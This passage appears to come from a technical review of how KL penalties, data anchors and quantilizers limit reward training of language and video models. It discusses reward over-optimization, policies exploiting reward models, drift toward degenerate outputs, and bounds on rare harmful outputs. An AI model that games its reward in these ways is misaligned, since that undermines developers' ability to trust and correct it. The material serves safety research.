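All of these tests used supervised fine-tuning. The only reinforcement learning experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with GRPO, using three random seeds.

| Anchor | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 90.7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 78.3% |
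| KL penalty, β = 1.0 | 61.3% |
| Random examples, 5% | 91.3% |
| Random examples, 20% | 93.7% |

The model scored 66.3% before training, so the strongest penalty left it slightly worse than it began, while the harmless examples did not. The researchers measured only mathematics here, so these figures show how much each anchor slows learning but not what the model kept. The training also contained nothing harmful that an anchor could have stopped the model from learning.

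### Realism in generated video

*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reference model gives poor guidance in some of the contexts the KL penalty covers. This differs from the usual complaint in language models, which is that the penalty covers too few contexts. The paper studies diffusion models, which generate an image or video by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the unfinished picture.

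A KL penalty for such a model compares the noise predictions of the policy and the reference at each step. The penalty is on-policy, so the comparison uses unfinished pictures generated by the policy. Ye and colleagues argue that as the reward pushes the policy toward unusual videos, these pictures become unlike anything in the reference's training data. The reference's predictions for them are then unreliable, and a policy that matches those predictions may still produce bad video. The difference at each step may also be small while the video drifts far over many steps.

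To test this, they trained the video model Cosmos2.5 with β = 0.1, ten times the largest value in their initial comparison. The KL grew until around the middle of training and then stayed stable. Controlling the KL was evidently not enough to keep the videos realistic, because they still developed unrealistic, noisy textures later in training.

The run is good evidence against treating a steady KL as a sign of safety, but it does not fully confirm the explanation. A stable divergence can still be large, so the policy may have settled far enough from the reference to produce bad videos even if the reference's predictions were sound. One could check this by measuring how accurately the reference denoises the kinds of pictures the policy was producing.

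Their alternative, data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), replaces the penalty with the standard diffusion training loss, computed on stored videos. The videos can be real or generated by the reference model before training. Like the pretraining term, this loss amounts to a forward KL from the data to the policy. Unlike PPO-ptx, DDRL pairs each stored video with the same prompt that the policy is being rewarded on.

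Putting a reward and a forward KL on the same prompt creates a problem from the earlier analysis, because the optimum can make a rare output with a high reward enormously more probable. Ye and colleagues solve this by transforming the reward. With ρ for the distribution of the stored data, they define

Z = β log [ Σ ρ(y) exp( r(y)/β ) ]

and replace r(y) with

g(y) = −exp( −( r(y) − Z )/β ).

The policy then maximizes the average of g minus KL(ρ || π). By the earlier formula for a forward penalty, the optimum is

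π(y) = ρ(y) / ( λ − g(y) ),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. If λ = 0, this becomes

π(y) = ρ(y) exp( ( r(y) − Z )/β ),

and the definition of Z ensures that these probabilities do sum to one. The result is the data distribution tilted exponentially by the reward. When the reference model generated the data, it is the same optimum that a reverse KL penalty has.

In the earlier example, three outputs had probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the transform changes the rewards to about −1.22, −0.45 and −0.16, which reduces the difference in reward between the rare output and the uncommon one from 1 to 0.28. Dividing each original probability by the size of its transformed reward gives new probabilities of 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06, exactly as under reverse KL. Without the transform, the rare output's probability would have been 0.47.

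Ye and colleagues, however, leave the transform out to keep their reward scales comparable with those of other methods. From each video's reward, they subtract the average for videos made from the same prompt, then divide by that group's standard deviation. The theorem about the optimum therefore doesn't describe the algorithm they used and can't explain their results. If DDRL produces better videos, the most likely reason is the steady supply of realistic examples.

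In the initial blind comparison, human voters saw pairs of videos, one from the original Cosmos2.5 model and one from a version trained with reinforcement learning. They preferred DDRL's video 32% of the time and the original's 16%, and called the rest a tie. Three runs with existing methods also increased the reward, but voters preferred their videos only 4% to 8% of the time and the original's 32% to 84%.

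The larger comparison covered two model sizes, two reward models and videos generated from either text or an image. DDRL won more votes than each rival in all eight settings, beating the other trained models by 3 to 13 percentage points. One rival, DanceGRPO, often earned a higher reward than DDRL. In the text-to-video test with the 2-billion-parameter model and the VideoAlign reward model, DanceGRPO scored 0.715 and DDRL 0.604, but voters favored DDRL by 10.5 percentage points. This would be expected if DanceGRPO was exploiting the reward model.

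Of the two baselines, only FlowGRPO used a KL penalty. DanceGRPO relied on starting from a fixed random seed, so its failures are not evidence about checkpoint anchors. FlowGRPO was also a weak baseline in some settings. In the same text-to-video test, it scored 0.408, no higher than the model before training. A fairer test would have compared DDRL with a KL-penalized model that had gained about as much reward.

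The two methods differed in other ways too. FlowGRPO used guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence on the video, and DDRL did not. DDRL also trained on extra videos, which could improve a generator without any reinforcement learning if they were good enough. Ye and colleagues report that synthetic videos work as well for the anchor, so better data is less likely to explain the whole result.

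DDRL preserved realism when training on an imperfect reward, and the videos were generated from the training prompts. The study is thus mainly about exploiting the reward, where the KL penalty was supposed to be strongest. It doesn't test whether a data anchor would protect a generator's skill with other kinds of prompt. It is also unclear how far the objection to the reference model applies to text. A language model's predictions may well be unreliable after a garbled opening, but text has no counterpart to the long series of half-finished pictures in which small errors can build up.

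### How evenly the studies matched the anchors

Uneven baselines could explain several of these results. In the clearest cases, the vision-language experiment had no KL-only run, the alignment-tax study used different algorithms, and FlowGRPO failed to gain reward in some of the video tests. The conduct study varied both anchors most thoroughly, but it measured retention only after supervised fine-tuning. The table includes InstructGPT for comparison.

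| Study | What the anchor was to preserve | Which anchor did better | How well data, compute and tuning matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Reading comprehension | Data anchor | Same model and prompts, and sweeps of both anchors; the data anchor used extra text and about twice the training time |
| Lin and colleagues | Reading, translation and common sense | No direct result; replay beat model averaging on reading only, and the KL penalty did worse than averaging | Different algorithms; up to four times as much replay text as alignment data; five amounts of replay and three values of β |
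| Phan and colleagues | Perception | Replay worked; adding a KL penalty helped little | Same number of steps and the same replay data; one value of β; no run with the penalty alone |
| Kaczér and colleagues | Good conduct and coherence | KL penalty for coherence, and for conduct in the larger model; data anchors for learning the new task | Same models and tasks; 5% extra data against an extra forward pass; several strengths of each; supervised fine-tuning |
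| Ye and colleagues | Realistic video | Data anchor | Same base models; extra videos for the data anchor; different use of guidance; unequal gains in reward |

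## What each anchor guarantees about rare and harmful outputs

Most of the comparisons so far measured retention by averaging over benchmark questions or sample conversations. A test with a few thousand questions would almost certainly miss a very bad output that appears once in a million answers. A developer who worries about such outputs needs an upper limit on how likely reward training can make them.

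### A limit on every output

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), provides a limit of this kind. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that people trust, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the resulting bound. Actions below the cutoff get probability zero, and those above it get their base probability divided by q, so for every action

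quantilizer's probability ≤ base probability / q.

With q = 0.01, an output that the base distribution produces once in a billion samples can appear at most once in ten million. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, likewise puts the expected harm from a 0.01-quantilizer at no more than 100 times that of the base distribution. Nobody has to know in advance which outputs are harmful, because the limit on frequency applies to every output.

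In the earlier example, three outputs had probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A 0.1-quantilizer would drop the first output and raise the probabilities of the second and third to 0.9 and 0.1. The third output would become ten times as likely, whereas a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.1 raised its probability to 0.9996.

A simpler method is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest reward. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* calls this almost as good. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so its probability rises by at most a factor of n.

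The guarantee weakens when a quantilizer makes repeated decisions. With q = 0.1, ten decisions in a row could make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. For a language model, the 1/q limit would therefore have to apply to whole answers or conversations instead of single tokens. The guarantee about harm also fails if very good outcomes can offset terrible ones in the base distribution's average, since the quantilizer might select the terrible ones.

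Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games with flawed rewards. They did better than agents that maximized the reward, but only one clearly beat plain imitation of the human players. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the top-ranked demonstrations, and the bound does not strictly apply to such approximations.

### What a KL penalty limits

A KL penalty limits an average over outputs, so a few outputs can become enormously more likely. Suppose some event, such as an answer that reveals a customer's password, has probability p under the reference model and s under the policy. Sorting all outputs into those two groups, event and no event, cannot increase the KL, so

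KL(policy || reference) ≥ s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log[ (1 − s)/(1 − p) ].

The right-hand side equals s log(1/p) + (1 − s) log[ 1/(1 − p) ] − H(s), where H(s) is the entropy of a two-way choice and never exceeds log 2. The middle term is never negative, so dropping it gives

s ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/p).

For a KL of 2 nats and an event with a probability of one in a billion under the reference model, the bound is 2.69/20.7, or about 0.13. This is nearly tight, because a policy that produces the event 11% of the time and otherwise copies the reference model has a KL of about 2 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.135 can also be 2 nats from the reference model, but it would produce the event at most about 7 times in a billion.

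At 10 nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues used for cheerful continuations, the bound rises to 0.52. To guarantee that the event happens at most one time in a million, the KL would have to stay below about 6 millionths of a nat, which would keep the policy so close to its reference model that it could hardly learn anything.

These figures allow for any policy at a given distance, while reward training targets a particular one. As derived earlier, the optimum is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a prior, the reference model, on evidence from the reward. If rewards differ by at most R, no output can be more than exp(R/β) times as likely at the optimum as under the reference model. A quantilizer with q = exp(−R/β) provides the same kind of limit.

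The limit weakens as β decreases. For rewards that differ by at most one point, the factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.02, the value InstructGPT used, it is about 5 × 10²¹, which rules out almost nothing. Always giving a one-in-a-billion answer adds 20.7 nats of KL, which at β = 0.02 lowers the reward by only 0.41 points, so the switch is worthwhile if that answer scores one point more than the others.

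In practice, PPO might never find that answer. The initial policy has about a 0.03% chance of sampling it in 256,000 episodes, the length of InstructGPT's run. In that case, the policy is safe because the search was limited, and a longer run or a better search could still find the answer.

The penalty works much better against text to which the reference model assigns almost no probability. *Catastrophic Goodhart* reports a search for token sequences that get high scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The highest-scoring sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. This may be part of why KL penalties are good at preventing gibberish. A fluent harmful answer can be far more probable, so the penalty does less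 to prevent it.

### What a data anchor limits

A data anchor doesn't provide even the weak limit that a KL penalty does. Suppose the data for a prompt contains two outputs, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards 0 and 1. A third output never appears in the data but has a reward of 2. The policy maximizes its average reward minus KL(data || policy), with a coefficient of 1 on the KL term.

The earlier formula for a forward penalty gives the two outputs in the data probabilities of 0.9/λ and 0.1/(λ − 1), where λ is at least 2, the highest reward. These probabilities are largest at λ = 2, where they are 0.45 and 0.10. The missing output gets the remaining 0.45 because it has the highest reward and is not in the penalty. Nearly half of the policy's answers are then an output that the data never contains, yet the forward KL is only 0.62 nats. Reverse KL would be infinite with the data distribution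 as the reference. If the missing output's reward were 10, its probability would rise to 0.90.

Forward KL limits the total probability of everything outside the data to 1 − exp(−KL). When the KL is 2 nats, the limit is 86%. The limit is the same for an unusual answer as for one that no person would write, and a trainer can't calculate it without knowing the entropy of the data.

Carey warns more generally that if a strategy gives any probability to an action absent from the demonstrations, its true performance can be arbitrarily bad, because the demonstrations provide no evidence about that action. He says methods based on a weighted sum of reward and imitation can fail this way, and PPO-ptx is one such method.

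The example makes PPO-ptx look safer than it is, because the pretraining term applies to documents and does not directly limit answers to the training prompts.

Forward KL is better than reverse KL at keeping old outputs from disappearing, which matters for safety, but the protection can be weak. If the starting distribution refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, a policy could stop refusing altogether at a reverse KL of 2.3 nats. At a forward KL of 2.3 nats, it would still have to refuse sometimes, but possibly as little as 5% of the time.

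### Whether the reference model is trustworthy

A KL penalty limits a policy only relative to its reference model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a model trained to imitate people may give too much probability to things those people would never do.

Training a model to imitate people keeps KL(people || reference) small, and the KL penalty keeps KL(policy || reference) small, but KL(policy || people) can still be infinite. This happens, for example, if the reference model and the policy both take some action 0.5% of the time and people never take it. KL(people || reference) can then be as low as 0.005 nats, and KL(policy || reference) can be zero.

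Pretraining minimizes forward KL, which allows a model to give some probability to behavior its data doesn't contain. A KL penalty toward that model during reinforcement learning then does nothing to reduce that probability.

Cohen and colleagues expect the gap to matter most in unfamiliar situations. They analyze an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's past behavior and gives more weight to those that can be written as shorter programs. For any program that predicts what people do, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, and then predicts whatever actions would earn the highest reward. Past data fits both programs equally well, so the imitator has to give both some weight.

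If the reward-seeking program is Δ bits longer, it has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the other program. A policy can therefore switch to reward-seeking behavior with a total KL of about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. This total doesn't grow with how long the behavior continues. Δ is small when both the event and the goal are simple to describe.

More training data hardly helps, because there is always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

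They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. The policy played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. A fixed penalty was hard to tune because it either had little effect or kept the policy from learning. They instead designed the policy to keep its KL from Mixtral within 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

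With 20 nats of KL, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student usually said nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few silent turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher only partly succeeded in staying silent. GPT-3.5 judged Mixtral's own teaching better than the trained policy's in 89% of comparisons at 20 nats and 85% at 10 nats. Lengthening conversations without raising the total KL did not make silence less frequent. A small KL per token can therefore be misleading, so developers should look at the total.

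Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they conclude that the policy was further from human behavior than from Mixtral. This is a guess, because they didn't examine the training data, and Mixtral could have learned about empty turns from the many badly formatted transcripts on the web. They acknowledge that the experiment supports only parts of the theory, but it does show that a policy can move from sensible replies to useless ones within a modest KL limit, because the reference model assigns high probability to continuing a simple pattern.

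Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model as a remedy. It would assign each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the trusted behavior gives it. Suppose one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The cautious model would use 0.6 and 0.1, and ask a person for help the remaining 30% of the time. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, no action is more likely under this model than under the trusted people, so a limit on KL from the model also limits KL from the people. But nobody has a practical way to build such a model for language, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse an ensemble of ordinary models as a substitute where a mistake could be catastrophic.

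Ye and colleagues' objection to KL penalties in video generation was similar.

### Reward models with extreme errors

Even a trustworthy reference model may not help if the reward model occasionally makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* treats the reward as the sum of an output's true value and an error. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of one larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The paper proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL close to zero, while their average true value stays about the same as the reference model's.

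Suppose that, with probability 10/t, the policy produces an output whose error is at least t, and that it otherwise behaves like the reference model. These outputs add at least 10 points to the average reward, whatever t is. The table shows the KL when the reference model's probability of an error above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is e^(−t), which is not.

| Minimum error, t | Policy's probability of such an output | KL if the tail is 1/t³ (nats) | KL if the tail is e^(−t) (nats) |
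|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points at an ever lower KL by choosing rarer and larger errors, whereas the KL stays near 10 nats with the exponential tail.

"Catastrophic" here means failing to gain any true value. The theorem doesn't imply that the individual outputs are harmful, and in the last row only one answer in 100,000 comes from the extreme group. Even at that rate, the answers could do a great deal of damage if the reward model overrates ones that help somebody make a weapon, but they would do little if it overrates ones that are worthless but harmless.

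The same paper gives some reassurance about current reward models, whose rewards looked mostly light-tailed on 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. A bounded reward also prevents this failure, though it could distort a task like stock trading, where real gains and losses are heavy-tailed. The paper proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper bound, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β falls.

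Independence is a strong assumption. Gao and colleagues observed over-optimization in the kind of setting where light tails and independence should have prevented it, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that errors in their reward models were related to true value. For example, a reward model might overrate confident answers, which could also be more likely to be false.

Later work has tried penalties that respond more strongly than KL when an output becomes much more likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tests one family of them, the Rényi divergences, on rewards with artificially heavy tails. The true reward at first rose with the proxy reward and then fell under a KL penalty, but the two moved together more consistently under higher-order Rényi divergences. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites earlier work in which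 a mixed chi-squared penalty reduced over-optimization more than reverse KL did.

The Rényi divergence of order α is

D = [ 1/(α − 1) ] log Σ π(y)^α ρ(y)^(1−α).

The Rényi divergence D of order α, taken from the policy π to the reference ρ, approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1. As α grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio π(y)/ρ(y), which is the quantity that a quantilizer limits. For α above 1, an event with reference probability p has probability at most (p·exp(D))^((α−1)/α) under the policy. The table applies this bound to an event with a reference probability of one in a billion and includes the two KL divergences for comparison.

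| Divergence held to 2 nats | Highest possible probability of the event |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 86% |
| Reverse KL | 11% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.009% |
| Rényi, infinite order | 0.0000007% |

A developer who wants to keep rare outputs rare would do better with a higher-order penalty than with a larger β alone. But such a penalty may be harder to estimate, because an average of large ratios depends heavily on rare samples that a batch of ordinary size will often miss. The penalty also depends on the reference model's probabilities, so any errors in them carry over.

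### Inspecting data and inspecting a model

Because a training corpus is readable text, a developer can search it for instructions on making explosives, count them and delete them before training. GPT-3's developers did a similar search for overlaps between benchmarks and training text.

It's much harder to inspect a model's distribution. A developer can compute the exact probability of any particular text, but a harmful event can be worded in countless ways and can depend on the prompt, so developers usually sample instead. If a million sampled answers contain no harmful one, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in a million, and only for prompts like those in the test. At a rate of 3 in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer could produce a harmful answer 3 times in 10,000, and the event bound for a policy at a KL of 2 nats is 21%.

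Inspecting the data still cannot replace inspecting the policy. Removing every harmful document changes what the data anchor trains the model to predict, but the policy can still give high probability to something the data lacks, as in the missing-output example. The inspection would also be incomplete in practice. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, for example, used about 2 million pretraining examples, far too many to read. Whatever the inspection misses can bring back unwanted behavior, as InstructGPT's toxicity scores showed.

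### Combining the anchors in a safety argument

A developer could use a KL penalty to argue that a harmful output will stay rare on prompts like those used in training. The developer would need evidence that the output is very rare under the reference model, that the reward has a known range R, and that β is large enough to keep exp(R/β) small. They would also need either evidence that training came close to the optimum or a direct measurement of the policy's KL from the reference model. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the argument would fail for any reward that varies by one point or more.

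A data anchor gives some reason to expect the policy to retain behavior shown in the data. If the data contains careful answers to dangerous requests, and the policy still predicts them well, then the policy probably still gives such answers at least some of the time. This inference is strongest when the data comes from the situations where the behavior matters, so random pretraining text is a poor choice for preserving refusals.

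Using both anchors limits new behavior and supports old behavior, and it covers both training prompts and documents. But the anchors aren't independent safeguards if the reference model learned from the same text. A misconception common in that text will also be probable under the reference model, so both anchors will tend to preserve it.

A developer could reduce this overlap by adding examples that correct the reference model's known faults, such as examples of careful behavior in unusual situations. Training the reference model on them before freezing it would make the bad behavior less likely in the distribution the KL penalty uses, and keeping them in the data anchor would help the policy retain the correction. To limit how much more likely any single output can become, the developer could sample several answers from the reference model and return the one with the highest reward. With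 16 samples, no answer becomes more than 16 times as likely as under the reference model, but every reply takes about 16 times as much computation to generate.
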